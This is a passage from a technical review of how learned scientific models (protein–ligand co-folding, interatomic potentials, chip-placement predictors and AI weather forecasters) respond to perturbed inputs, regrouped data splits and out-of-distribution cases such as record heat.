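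They also changed the ligands. In one series, they added methyl groups to glucose one at a time, which makes it bulkier and removes the hydrogen bonds that hold it in the enzyme glucose dehydrogenase. In another, they replaced ATP's negatively charged tail with groups carrying a charge of +1, +2 or +3.

The expected result came from funnel metadynamics, a physics-based simulation that drives the ligand in and out of the pocket and estimates how likely it is to be bound. The table compares these estimates with the model's predictions.

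| Change | Bound in simulation | Predictions of the four co-folding models |
|---|---|---|
| CDK2 and ATP, unchanged | 61% | All place ATP in the pocket |
| Pocket residues replaced by glycine | 42% | All keep ATP in the same binding mode |
| Replaced by phenylalanine | 0% | RoseTTAFold and Chai-1 keep ATP inside the pocket; AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 shift it but leave it around the pocket |
| Replaced by dissimilar residues | 0% | All keep ATP in the pocket |
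| Glucose, unchanged | 91% | All find the right pocket |
| Glucose with one methyl group | 81% | Chai-1 moves it out; the others hardly change |
| Glucose fully methylated | 0% | Chai-1, AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold move it out; Boltz-1 leaves it close to the original site |
| ATP with a tail of charge +3 | 0% | AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 partly displace it; RoseTTAFold and Chai-1 hardly move it |

The results for phenylalanine and dissimilar residues are clear failures if the simulation is right. Several of those predictions contain overlapping atoms. The glycine result is much weaker evidence of failure. After this change, ATP still touches the protein's backbone and stays bound 42 per cent of the time in the simulation, compared with 61 per cent in the real protein, so a model that keeps ATP in place may be making a reasonable prediction.

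In the glucose series, changing the prediction more did not always make it more accurate. Masters and colleagues say Chai-1 responded as expected to the first methyl group, but in their own simulation, glucose with one methyl group is still bound 81 per cent of the time. Chai-1 therefore responded too early, and the three models that hardly changed their predictions were more accurate. With two methyl groups, the simulated figure falls to 6 per cent, and Chai-1's prediction becomes the best.

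The second detailed case was the protein MEK1 bound to an inhibitor, a complex that was not in any of the models' training data. After Masters and colleagues replaced seven pocket residues, AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 still placed the inhibitor almost where it had been. RoseTTAFold had failed on the unmodified protein too. Memory of that exact complex cannot explain the result, but the models had seen other proteins with similar pockets.

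### How common the failure is

Masters and colleagues then tested AlphaFold 3 alone, applying the three kinds of replacement to 285 complexes from CASF-2016, a standard test set. Before any replacement, AlphaFold 3 placed the ligand within 2 ångströms of its measured position in 78 per cent of the complexes with a confidence score above 80. After the replacements, it still placed the ligand there in 42 to 52 per cent, depending on the kind of replacement.

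If the complexes that kept their pose were all among the 78 per cent that AlphaFold 3 originally got right, it moved the ligand in between a third and almost half of those cases. It therefore often responds to changes in the pocket, but more often than not it leaves the ligand in place. It is unclear how many of the unmoved ligands are errors, because the published simulations cover CDK2 and glucose dehydrogenase but not these 285 complexes, and the ligand might really remain bound in some of the glycine cases.

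This failure is under-sensitivity, the opposite of what Holtz and Cheng found. The correct answer changes a lot, so S(x′) − S(x) is large, but the prediction barely changes, so f(x′) − f(x) is close to zero. If the original prediction was exactly right, the new error equals the change that the model missed. The chip experiment could not have detected this failure because its moves leave the correct answer unchanged.

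### Whether a heavily mutated protein has a correct answer

Masters and colleagues had no measured structure for CDK2 with 11 phenylalanines in its pocket. A real protein altered this much might not fold, and then ATP would have no correct position. Funnel metadynamics cannot show whether it would fold, because building the funnel around an existing pocket means assuming that the protein has folded.

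If the altered proteins don't fold, AlphaFold 3 is still making an error, but a different one, because it is confidently predicting complexes that don't exist. A co-folding model always returns a complex, so it can indicate an unfolded protein or a ligand that has drifted away only by lowering its confidence score. In the 285 complexes, however, the share of ligands that stayed in place hardly depended on that score.

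In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) replaced between 5 and 70 per cent of the residues in 200 proteins, choosing substitutions meant to be as disruptive as possible. With 40 per cent replaced, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same overall fold for single-chain proteins on average. Its average confidence was 0.62 when 20 per cent of residues had changed, still above the usual threshold of 0.6 for a good prediction.

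These comparisons are with AlphaFold 3's own prediction for the original protein, not with experiments. Natural proteins that differ at 40 per cent of their positions usually share a fold, but natural selection has removed the variants that don't work, and these substitutions did not go through that selection. Feldman and colleagues also tested 15 proteins that experiments have shown to switch between two folds, and directed the mutations at the residues or regions responsible for the switch. The predicted structures again changed little until 40 per cent of the residues had been replaced. The correct result is better known for these proteins, though laboratories have not necessarily tested these particular mutations.

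Experimental measurements exist for gentler changes. In *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure*, Liu, Calabrese and O'Hern (2026) collected 6,967 pairs of original and mutated proteins that differ in one residue, with crystal structures for both. Because repeated measurements of the same protein differ slightly, they divided the change caused by each mutation by this natural variation. The correlation between AlphaFold 3's predicted changes and the measured ones was about 0.55 at the site of the mutation, and about 0.2 among mutations with large measured effects.

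Some drop is expected, because correlations usually shrink when the data cover a narrower range. But Liu, Calabrese and O'Hern applied the same restriction to a simple physical quantity, the change in how much of the protein's surface near the mutation is exposed to water. Its correlation with the measured change was about 0.6 and did not fall, so AlphaFold 3 likely really is worse at large changes. The physical quantity can't replace the model, because calculating it requires the mutant's structure. The results were similar for 181 mutants that were not in AlphaFold 3's training or validation data.

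This study largely answers the objection that the mutants' true structures are unknown. The low correlation shows that AlphaFold 3 poorly predicts how much a given mutation will disturb the structure, but it doesn't show that the predicted changes are too small. The dataset also contains only mutants that folded well enough to crystallise, so it provides little evidence about the drastic replacements in CDK2.

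### Why the predictions respond so little

Masters and colleagues suspect that the cause is how the input is prepared. Most co-folding models receive the protein's sequence, an alignment of related sequences, and the known structures of similar proteins, called templates. CDK2 has about 300 residues, so a database search will probably still find the same relatives and templates after 11 of them are changed. The model then receives almost the same input, although nearly everything that touched the ligand is different. Input preparation may therefore hide a large change in the chemistry, whereas the RUDY wiring estimate in the chip example magnified a tiny movement of the pins.

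ESMFold, a protein model that doesn't use alignments, fits this explanation. When Feldman and colleagues replaced 20 to 40 per cent of residues, its predicted folds changed much more than AlphaFold 3's. They note that a different training objective might be the reason, and that nobody has shown ESMFold's new structures to be correct. *Template Bias in AlphaFold 3 Impedes Analysis of Point Mutations* reports that even a single mutation can change the templates AlphaFold 3 finds, so some changes in its predictions may be unrelated to the physics of the mutation.

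Another explanation is the training data. Lu and Huang (2026), in *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling*, note that structure predictors often learn only from positive examples. A database of measured complexes contains ligands that did bind, so it gives a model little information about what prevents binding. The model's confidence score then estimates how good the pose is, assuming the ligand binds at all.

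More or better data might not be enough if the networks are badly designed for learning physics. In 2026, *Boltz-1 as a force field* tested this by training Boltz-1's architecture to predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms. The architecture did worse than networks designed for that task. The study traced the problem to how Boltz-1 represents the distances between atoms in its attention layers, which determine how strongly each part of the molecule influences the others. Revising this representation made the predicted energies significantly more accurate. That is good evidence that the original design makes energies harder to learn, but it doesn't show that a co-folding model with the revision would stop placing ATP in a ruined binding pocket.

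*Boltz-Perturb* instead attributes the difficulty to how the model searches for the binding position. Co-folding models start from random atomic positions and refine them step by step. When the researchers gave Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, the true coordinates, they found that the model treated the correct binding position as favourable, but its normal procedure often failed to reach it. Both explanations could be true, because a model may treat the correct position for an ordinary ligand as favourable without having learned which residues make it correct.

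In *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, Hasyim (2026) examined the whole range of structures that Boltz-2 can generate, including very rare ones. The shapes changed in physically reasonable ways but were biased towards crystal structures near the training data, so the claim that co-folding models have learned no physics is too strong. Mutation experiments don't measure how accuracy falls with distance from the training structures, or how well the models do on new drug targets.

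### Learned forces between atoms

Many simulations of materials need the force on every atom. The program calculates the forces, moves each atom a tiny distance, and repeats this many thousands of times. The usual reference is density functional theory (DFT), which calculates the energy from the distribution of electrons and is slow. A machine-learned interatomic potential estimates the same energy E much faster, and the force on an atom at position x is the downhill slope of that energy:

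F = −dE/dx

Some potentials predict the forces directly instead of deriving them from the energy, which is even faster. Universal potentials are meant to work for most of the periodic table. Developers test them by comparing their predicted energies and forces with DFT results on held-out arrangements of atoms.

Molecular and materials models are well suited to perturbation experiments because moving an atom nearly always gives another valid input, and DFT can compute the correct answer for it. The difficulty is choosing which perturbations to check, since each check takes a lot of computation.

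*MLIP Detective* (Okuno, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2026) uses agents based on language models to look for failures in machine-learned interatomic potentials. The agents propose physical situations in which a potential might fail, run simulations of them that need little compute, and compare the results with those of other potentials. Human experts then check the most suspicious cases.

An early version examined the universal potential MACE-MPA-0 on carbon monoxide attached to a copper surface. An existing benchmark scores the adsorption energy, the energy that binds the molecule to the surface. MACE-MPA-0 matches the measured value to within 0.04 electronvolts (eV), its best result among the 36 systems tested. But this benchmark covers only the molecule's final resting position. When Okuno and colleagues followed the molecule away from the surface, MACE-MPA-0 predicted a barrier 0.208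 eV above the energy of the free molecule. Density functional theory calculations on 25 atomic arrangements along the same path gave a barrier of only 0.022 eV.

The difference is large enough to matter. Under the usual exponential law for thermally activated processes, an extra 0.186 eV at room temperature slows a process by a factor of

exp(0.186 / 0.0259) ≈ 1,300

A simulation with this potential could therefore get the binding strength right but the rate of attachment or release wrong by three orders of magnitude. The potential is over-sensitive because its predicted energy rises far more than the true energy as the molecule moves. This is also a practical example of the theoretical point that a predictor can match the reference at a test point and have the wrong slope nearby.

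The finding does not show how common such barriers are. The agents investigated eight possible weaknesses, and only this one proved serious. MACE-MPA-0 also predicts smaller barriers for nitric oxide leaving palladium (0.095 and 0.117 eV on two surfaces) and none for carbon monoxide leaving ruthenium or iridium. The DFT check covers only the copper case.

Other work suggests that potentials tend to be least reliable away from stable structures. *Symmetry-restricted energy landscapes as a benchmark for machine learned interatomic potentials* (2026) compared maps of predicted energy with DFT and found that most models were accurate near stable structures. Further away, some predicted false minima, and some showed under-sensitivity by predicting no rise in energy when atoms came much too close together.

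### Inconsistent training labels

A later version of the search found a much larger error in MACE-MPA-0, which had a different cause. For some combinations of metal and adsorbed atom or molecule, the potential gives the bound system a higher energy than its separated parts. For oxygen on nickel, the difference is 3.09 eV, although the oxygen sits at a normal bonding distance. Okuno and colleagues tested 14 metals with 8 adsorbates. The error appeared in 27 of the 40 combinations in one group and in none of the other 72.

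A rule in the Materials Project, a database whose calculations supplied much of the training data, defines the group. Standard DFT describes the electrons of some transition metals poorly, so the database adds a correction, the Hubbard U, but only when the material also contains oxygen or fluorine. Pure nickel and nickel oxide therefore have energies on two different scales. A potential trained on both has to shift from one scale to the other, and it does so as an oxygen atom approaches the metal.

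The pattern matches this explanation closely. Fluorine triggers the anomaly, but sulphur, which is chemically similar to oxygen, does not. Okuno and colleagues also used SevenNet-Omni, a potential that can imitate several training datasets. Switching it from consistently calculated data to the mixed data raised the average energy by 4.8 eV inside the group but changed it by only 0.02 eV outside. They ran no new DFT calculations for this anomaly because earlier work had already documented the same problem.

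This should count as a separate kind of failure, because the potential has learned its training labels and those labels contradict each other. A held-out split of the same database would contain the same contradiction, so a model could reproduce it and still score well. An independent benchmark of 36 adsorption systems does reveal it, with very large errors in 5 systems, all involving nickel or cobalt with oxygen. The obvious remedy is to recalculate the labels consistently. Training on more perturbed examples with the same labels would only reinforce the contradiction.

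### Comparing potentials with measured minerals

*UniFFBench* (Mannan, Bihani and colleagues, 2025) compared six universal potentials with laboratory measurements of about 1,500 minerals. Each simulation ran for 50,000 steps after an initial settling phase. Each step starts from the positions the last one produced, so small errors in the forces can move the atoms into arrangements unlike any in the training data.

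ORB and MatterSim completed all the simulations, while CHGNet and M3GNet failed on more than 85 per cent. MACE and SevenNet completed between about 75 and 95 per cent, depending on the type of mineral. Errors in energy and force early in a run were poor predictors of which simulations would fail. CHGNet and M3GNet had uneven forces between atoms at short range, with 100 to 1,000 times the curvature of a smooth textbook potential, which would explain why their simulations failed.

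The potentials that remained stable were still not accurate enough for many purposes. Mannan and colleagues consider a density error of 2 to 3 per cent acceptable in practice. The four most stable potentials had average errors of up to about 10 per cent. Two newer ones trained on far more data, UMA and MACE-OMAT, completed every simulation but had density errors of 5.34 and 6.89 per cent.

Some of this error comes from DFT. On a subset of ten minerals, the potentials' predicted densities had an average error of 5.2 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent for DFT. Even a potential that reproduced DFT exactly would therefore only just meet the practical limit, and comparing a potential only with experiment does not show whether its error comes from DFT or from a failure to reproduce DFT.

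Mannan and colleagues also calculated the stiffness of 100 minerals. This is very close to a perturbation experiment, because each crystal is deformed by at most one part in 10,000 and the change in stress is recorded. ORB, which had been perfectly stable, had errors above 80 per cent for every component of stiffness. ORB predicts forces directly, so those forces need not be the slope of any energy. UMA was also stable, but its errors for two common measures of stiffness were 77 and 79 per cent.

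The procedure may have added to these errors, so the individual percentages are somewhat uncertain. After each deformation, the program let the atoms settle until no force exceeded 0.05 eV per ångström. For a bond of typical stiffness, a deformation this small changes the force by only a few thousandths of an eV per ångström, so the atoms may hardly have moved before the program stopped. All the potentials went through the same procedure, so it doesn't explain why ORB did so much worse than the others.

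Smooth behaviour does not guarantee accuracy in other tests either. In *Benchmarking Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials on Elemental Systems*, Tahmasbi, Knüpfer and colleagues (2025) used five potentials to search for the stable structures of pure elements. Potentials with smoother energy surfaces made the search easier but did not necessarily give more accurate energies.

### Consistency checks without a reference

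Some errors can be detected without DFT or experiment. For example, rotating a cluster of atoms must not change its energy. If pushing atom A changes the force on atom B, pushing B must change the force on A by the same amount. Rules like these are called metamorphic relations. They link the outputs for related inputs, so checking them doesn't require knowing the correct value of either output.

Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, turned 14 physical requirements into a test suite called PESCERT and applied it to 64 potentials. If d is the size of a violation and λ a tolerance fixed for each check, then

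score = exp(−d/λ)

so a perfect result scores 1 and a violation equal to the tolerance scores 0.37. The overall score is the geometric mean of the 14 scores, so one very bad result pulls it down sharply.

There is no official pass mark, but the scores fall fairly clearly into two groups. MACE-MPA-0 scores highest, at 0.95, and NEP89 and most of the MACE and GRACE potentials score above 0.9. In *ILMlip* (2026), Hänseroth and Dreßler report scores of 0.89 to 0.93 for their six new potentials. The ORB-v3 potentials score between 0.02 and 0.23, the two PET potentials score about 0.1, and UMA-S-1p2 scores 0.21.

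A potential can rank high on an accuracy leaderboard and still do badly on perturbation tests. PET-OAM-XL is among the best potentials on Matbench Discovery, which tests whether a model can pick out stable crystals, but it scores 0.11 on PESCERT. The ordinary average of its 14 scores would be 0.75. Its main fault is that its energies or forces change incorrectly under rotation, which training on rotated copies could reduce. The leader on Matbench Discovery in November 2026, DPA-4.1-MAX-OAM-PFT, was not among the 64 potentials tested.

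No learned potential scores well when its curvature is checked at its own energy minimum. Moving or rotating a whole cluster there should not change its energy. The best potential scores 0.86 and the median is 0.61, while a simple textbook formula scores 0.999. Hänseroth and Dreßler conclude that users should validate calculations of atomic vibrations with particular care. The result is puzzling for the MACE potentials because they pass the rotation check perfectly. If the energy never changes under rotation, the curvature in that direction must be zero at a true minimum. Their scores may be lower because the search stopped slightly short of the minimum, or because of other soft or unstable vibrations, which also lower the score.

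MACE-MPA-0's top position shows the limits of these tests, because the same potential predicts a false barrier above copper and an energy several electronvolts too high for oxygen on nickel. An energy surface can contain both errors and still be smooth and symmetrical, with slopes that match its forces. Hänseroth and Dreßler call a high score "necessary, not sufficient", and the textbook formula that scores 0.99 describes real materials poorly.

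The checks can still reveal damage that held-out error misses. Hänseroth and Dreßler used three methods to fine-tune a small universal MACE potential on 572 DFT calculations of molybdenum disulphide with missing sulphur atoms. They then simulated a different material, a crystal of eight-atom sulphur rings, at 300 kelvin.

| Further training | Held-out force error (eV/Å) | PESCERT score | Simulation of the sulphur crystal |
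|---|---|---|---|
| All weights free to change | 0.055 | 0.04 | Failed at step 140 |
| Original weights fixed, small additions trained | 0.060 | 0.88 | Completed 10,000 steps |
| General training data mixed in | 0.151 | 0.99 | Completed 10,000 steps |

All three versions had a lower force error than the original potential and closely reproduced the energy barrier that the training was meant to capture. The version with the lowest error heated the sulphur crystal to nearly 2,000 kelvin within 100 steps.

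This is one of the clearest cases of a serious failure despite a good score, but the failure occurred on a new material, so it is strictly a distribution shift rather than an error close to a test input. The low PESCERT score also reflects damage away from the fine-tuning data, because it comes from small clusters and crystals of pure elements, not from molybdenum disulphide. Finding out how the same potential behaves after small movements of the atoms in molybdenum disulphide itself would require a separate test, with DFT rerun on the altered positions.

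## Tests that regroup the data or collect new data

In an ordinary held-out split, many test examples closely resemble training examples. Researchers can measure how much a score depends on that resemblance by splitting the same data differently, or by collecting new data that differ from the training set in a known way. These tests cover natural shifts, such as a new circuit, an unfamiliar protein or record heat, rather than small changes to familiar inputs.

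### How well a lookup can score

Many programs that predict how strongly a drug molecule binds to a protein are trained on PDBbind, a database of measured complexes, and tested on a benchmark called CASF. In *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025) compared every complex in the benchmark with every complex in the database by the protein's shape, the bound molecule's chemistry and its position in the pocket. They found nearly 600 close matches, involving 49 per cent of the benchmark's complexes.

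They then wrote a program that uses such matches without learning anything about binding. It finds the five training complexes most similar to a test complex and averages their measured binding strengths. On the 285 complexes of the 2016 benchmark, its predictions had a correlation of 0.716 with the measurements, competitive with some published neural networks. A version that compared only the ligands, not the proteins, reached 0.707.

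Graber and colleagues removed the training complexes that matched the benchmark (4 per cent of the total) and a further 7.8 per cent that largely duplicated each other. The lookup's correlation fell to 0.653. Pafnucy, a network from 2018, had the lowest error of any model tested on the full benchmark when it trained on the original data. After retraining on the cleaned data, it was not much better than the lookup. Another network, GenScore, lost much less accuracy, and the researchers' own network kept a high score. Near-duplicates therefore inflate some models' scores far more than others' and can change which model looks best.

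However, the filter may exaggerate the effect. It compares binding strengths first, and keeps a training complex that resembles a test complex if the two bind with different strengths. A model that relies on similar examples then loses the helpful ones and keeps the misleading ones. A filter that ignored binding strength would give a better estimate of how much near-duplicates raised the earlier scores.

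The same risk applies to interatomic potentials when their data come from simulations, because successive snapshots differ only by tiny movements of the atoms. If a random split puts snapshots from the same simulation in both the training and test sets, the test score gives little indication of how well the potential will work on another material, such as the sulphur crystal that overheated in the fine-tuning experiment.

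### Holding out whole designs on CircuitNet

A random split of CircuitNet has the same problem. In *GIF*, Thorat, Meng and colleagues (2026) avoided it by grouping the layouts by design. Their network predicts IR drop, the loss of supply voltage as current flows through a chip's power wiring. In one experiment on the 28-nanometre data, they trained on four designs, used a fifth for validation and tested on the sixth, zero-riscy-b.

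The training designs included zero-riscy-a, which appears to be another version of the same processor. Grouping by design name may therefore still put closely related designs in both the training and test sets. Thorat and colleagues ran a second experiment that held out both versions. If training on zero-riscy-a had helped a lot, the correlation with the correct maps should have fallen, but it rose from 0.92 to 0.95. They also changed the training settings and tested on two designs instead of one, so the comparison doesn't prove that training on zero-riscy-a made no difference.

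They report no result for a random split, so we can't tell from their figures how much random splitting inflates scores on CircuitNet. A simple way to measure this would be to train the same network on the same number of layouts under both kinds of split and compare the errors.

Grouping also shows how few independent examples a large dataset may contain. Thorat and colleagues tested on 3,456 layouts from the 14-nanometre version of CircuitNet, but all were of one processor, so they count as a single example for estimating accuracy on new circuits. Two other processors supplied 96 per cent of the training layouts. Kim notes that many academic results in this field have failed to generalise across designs and manufacturing generations, and a test on one processor is unlikely to detect such a failure.

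### PPAPlace: weak rankings and better chips

A signal on a chip must reach its destination by a deadline. Its slack is the time to spare, which is negative if the signal is late. Engineers judge a placement by its worst negative slack, which is the slack of the latest signal, and its total negative slack, which is the sum of the slack at all the points where signals arrive late. The predictor in *PPAPlace* estimates both from the positions of the cells and was trained on placements of ten circuits.

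Its main job is to rank placements of the same circuit, so the paper measures accuracy by Kendall's τ. If the predictor puts C pairs of placements in the right order and D pairs in the wrong order, then

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

and the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2. A τ of zero is no better than tossing a coin.

The paper reports that the predictor ranked placements of unseen circuits much better in one test than in another. On new placements of five circuits excluded from training, τ averaged 0.58 for the worst slack, so the predictor put about 79 per cent of placement pairs in the right order. In the second test, it was trained on nine of the ten training circuits and ranked placements of the tenth. Its τ ranged from 0.07 to 0.28, so it ordered 54 to 64 per cent of pairs correctly.

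Similarity between circuits does not explain the gap. Three of the five excluded circuits are closely related to circuits in the training set, but the other two, both Ariane processors, are not, and they still scored 0.62 and 0.51. Several of the ten training circuits are also related to others among the ten, but none scored above 0.28. Training on nine circuits instead of ten should not matter much either. Perhaps the ten circuits are harder to rank, or the two tests differed in a way the paper doesn't describe. An engineer with a new circuit could get anything from a nearly random ranking to a fairly good one.

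A third test changed the program that produced the placements. The predictor was trained on placements from DREAMPlace. On placements from another program, RTLMP, its average rank correlation (Spearman's ρ, another measure of agreement between rankings) fell from 0.77 to 0.61. This test covered the five excluded circuits and two of the training circuits, and the average was about 0.61 for both groups. Training on a circuit gave no visible advantage once the placement program changed, though two circuits are too few to be sure. A split that groups by circuit but takes every placement from one program would not reveal this drop.

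Despite its low figures in the second test, the predictor helped improve the circuits' timing. *PPAPlace* added the predicted timing to DREAMPlace's optimization objectives, then adjusted the finished placements to improve the predicted timing further. After complete routing of the five excluded circuits, the worst negative slack was on average 22 per cent smaller than with the standard hierarchical method, and the total negative slack was 51 per cent smaller. These figures come from the routed designs, so errors in the predictor could not inflate them.

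A weak ranking can still be useful because an optimiser needs a guide that is right more often than wrong. Suppose an engineer generates 100 placements and keeps the one with the best prediction. If the predictions and the true values follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, this captures on average a share r of the gain from choosing the truly best placement. Under the same assumption,

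r = sin(πτ/2)

so a τ of 0.28 captures 43 per cent of the possible gain, a τ of 0.07 captures 11 per cent, and a τ of 0.58 captures 79 per cent.

*PPAPlace* follows the slope of the prediction instead of choosing among finished placements, so it also tested the slope. It moved the cells of finished placements in 100 random directions per circuit, reran the design flow through global routing, and compared the true changes with the predicted ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, agreement averaged 0.53 for worst slack and 0.46 for total slack. Both scores were positive for all five circuits, so following the predicted slope should usually help.

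*PPAPlace* set the weight of the timing prediction by trying four values on swerv_wrapper, one of the five test circuits, and keeping the best. This may have made the result look slightly better. Without that circuit the average improvements are 21 and 53 per cent, so the conclusion hardly changes.

### Familiar and unfamiliar protein complexes

Developers of co-folding models usually split their data by date, training on structures released before a certain day and testing on later ones. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) examined how well this works. They collected 2,600 complexes released after the training cutoff of AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and Protenix, and compared each with the training structures.

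The similarity score multiplies the share of the binding pocket that two complexes have in common by how closely their ligands overlap in volume and chemical features. It runs from 0 to 100 and is high only when similar ligands sit in similar positions in similar pockets. Three quarters of the ligands in the new structures scored above 50. Laboratories often study the same protein with many related molecules, so a later structure may not be a new problem. The largest family in the collection has 171 structures of one coronavirus enzyme.

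Splitting by protein sequence doesn't solve this, because proteins with quite different sequences can have the same fold and pocket. Škrinjar and colleagues found many close matches that the usual limit of 40 per cent sequence identity misses.

All four models succeeded less often as similarity to the training data fell. A prediction counted as a success if it met the usual 2-ångström limit and also got the ligand's contacts with the protein right. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) reports that in the least similar group, with similarity below 20, AlphaFold 3 succeeded on 29 per cent of the 90 ligands and the other three models on 16 to 28 per cent.

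AlphaFold 3's success rate of about 81 per cent comes from PoseBusters, a standard test set in which 87 per cent of the complexes have a similarity above 50. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model succeeds on 88 per cent of familiar complexes and 30 per cent of unfamiliar ones. Its overall score would be

0.87 × 88 + 0.13 × 30 ≈ 80 per cent

A developer who saw only the overall score would have no idea that the model fails on most unfamiliar complexes.

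Škrinjar and colleagues tested whether unfamiliar complexes are harder for any method. They gave the measured protein structures to a conventional docking program, which uses physics-based scoring to fit a ligand into a pocket. The program did about equally well at every level of similarity to the training complexes. This suggests that the unfamiliar ligands are not unusually hard to place, although the program can't be compared fairly with co-folding models because it had information that they have to predict. In another comparison, they copied the ligand's position from the most similar training complex and adjusted it slightly. For familiar complexes, this was nearly as accurate as AlphaFold 3.

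More training data helped mainly by making more of the test cases similar to training examples. Boltz-2 trained on over 25,000 more database entries than Boltz-1, but its success rate was no higher at a given level of similarity to the training data. Variety seems to matter more than quantity, since the models did better on ligands that occur in many different proteins, such as cofactors, even when the particular complex was unlike those in the training data. *We Still Haven't Found What We're Looking For* reports that two later models, PEARL and a preview of OpenFold3, also perform poorly on complexes unlike their training data.

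Zhang, Friesner and colleagues (2026), in *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*, grouped their data by family instead. GPCRs are receptors in the cell membrane and a major class of drug targets. The researchers tested Boltz-1x on 253 structures from families with no structure released before the model's cutoff. The model predicted the receptors' main helices well, but placed the ligand within 2.5 ångströms of its measured position only 37 per cent of the time. It often put ligands that bind elsewhere on the receptor into the main pocket.

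In the GPCR study, accuracy showed no clear trend with similarity to the training data. This may not contradict the finding of Škrinjar and colleagues, because the GPCR study compared receptor sequences and ligand chemistry separately and did not measure whether similar ligands sat in similar positions. Excluding whole families also left fewer close matches, and a trend is harder to see over a narrower range of similarity.

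Another of the study's results agrees with the findings of Škrinjar and colleagues. Boltz-2's training data include 73 of the 253 structures, and its improvement over Boltz-1x was mostly on those. On the other 180, the difference was not statistically significant. The study comes from Columbia University and the software company Schrödinger, and it recommends repairing the predictions with Schrödinger's own tools. The company's commercial interest is a reason for some caution about that recommendation, but it has little bearing on the comparison between the two Boltz models.

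Predictors sometimes do well on new data. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* compared predictions with 489 new structures of the enzyme Mac1. AlphaFold 3 put the centre of the ligand within 2.5 ångströms of the right place in 92 per cent of them, compared with 80 per cent for conventional docking. Some of the accurate predictions were for ligands unlike those in the training data. This standard is looser than one that also checks the ligand's orientation. All the structures involve one protein, so the result shows that the models can handle new ligands in a single pocket, which is easier than handling new ligands and new pockets together.

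### Weather outside the historical record

As the climate warms, weather models regularly receive temperatures that are not in their training data. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected cases from 2018 and 2020 that broke the local 1979–2017 record for the calendar month. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records for 2020, though one heat wave can produce many records at neighbouring places and times.

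Over all the weather of 2020, the learned models GraphCast and Fuxi predicted temperature better than HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution conventional model, at most forecast lengths. On record-breaking weather, HRES did better than every learned model at almost all lengths. The learned models' predictions were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues conclude that these models cannot extrapolate properly, as if their predictions had a soft upper limit.

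Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) object in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that the comparison is between two different kinds of forecast. A model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes, whereas HRES calculates one possible outcome. The average is less extreme than many of those outcomes.

A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Let y be the amount by which the temperature differs from normal, and suppose that a forecast has the same spread as y and a correlation r with it. If both are normally distributed, the best estimate of the average outcome is the forecast difference multiplied by r. On days when the true difference is y,

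average shortfall of the original forecast = (1 − r) y

average shortfall of the estimated average = (1 − r²) y

With r = 0.95 and a standard deviation of 5 °C, the typical error over all days is 1.58 °C for the original forecast and 1.56 °C for the average. On days 15 °C above normal, the original is too low by a mean of 0.75 °C and the average by a mean of 1.46 °C. The average is more accurate overall but less accurate on extremes, although both forecasts contain the same information. The average's shortfall also grows in proportion to y, so the pattern that Zhang, Fischer and colleagues found can occur without a failure to extrapolate.

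Averaging cannot explain all their results, though. They also measured how well each model separates records from other cases as the threshold for forecasting a record varies. Multiplying every forecast difference by the same number would not change this measure, because the forecasts would stay in the same order. HRES still did better than GraphCast on this measure. The study compared GraphCast with a reanalysis and HRES with ECMWF's own starting analysis, which may account for some of the gap.

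Wessel and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing only models that produce a range of forecasts. They tested two learned models, WeatherGen (based on GenCast) and WeatherNext2, against the conventional ECMWF ensemble on the heat of 2022. Between 39 and 45 per cent of record temperatures were higher than every forecast in the conventional ensemble, compared with 11 to 21 per cent for WeatherGen and 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext2. A standard statistical correction reduced the conventional figure to between 9 and 16 per cent, so much of the gap arose because the conventional ensemble's forecasts were too cool and too similar to each other. But the learned models still gave better probabilities for extreme heat than the corrected ensemble.

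These results make it hard to claim that learned weather models in general fail on record heat. They cover only heat in one year, and the records are relative to 1979 to 2017. If a model's training data included later years, some of these temperatures were not new to it.

Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the learned weather model FourCastNet with and without the strongest tropical cyclones in the historical data, then tested them on storms of the highest category. The versions were about equally accurate on ordinary global weather, but the one trained only on weaker storms could not accurately forecast the strongest ones. When the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model still forecast strong storms there with some skill, presumably because it had learned from storms in other basins.

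Dubai's 2024 rainfall fits this pattern. It was a "gray swan", which *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* defines as an event that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the historical record. GraphCast predicted it well. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues suggest that the rainfall may have resembled past extremes in other regions, in which case GraphCast's training data may have included similar events.

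Newer models also do much better on cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) examined 178 cyclones and found that two learned models in operational use had a larger advantage over the conventional ensemble near cyclones than worldwide. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model that was also trained on a dedicated cyclone database and predicts storm strength better than specialised conventional models. Earlier forecasts therefore made storms too weak at least partly because of the models' training data and methods. But neither result shows how these newer models would handle a kind of storm absent from their training data, which is what the FourCastNet experiment tested.

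### Whether better test scores carry over

Miller and colleagues (2021) found that models with higher accuracy on familiar data often tend to have higher accuracy on shifted data too. Accuracy may fall for every model while their ranking stays roughly the same, so an ordinary test score can still help identify the best model.

The co-folding results partly fit this. In the full comparison by Škrinjar and colleagues, AlphaFold 3 scored slightly higher than the three other original models. It also scored highest of the four in the least familiar group, but only by one ligand out of 90.

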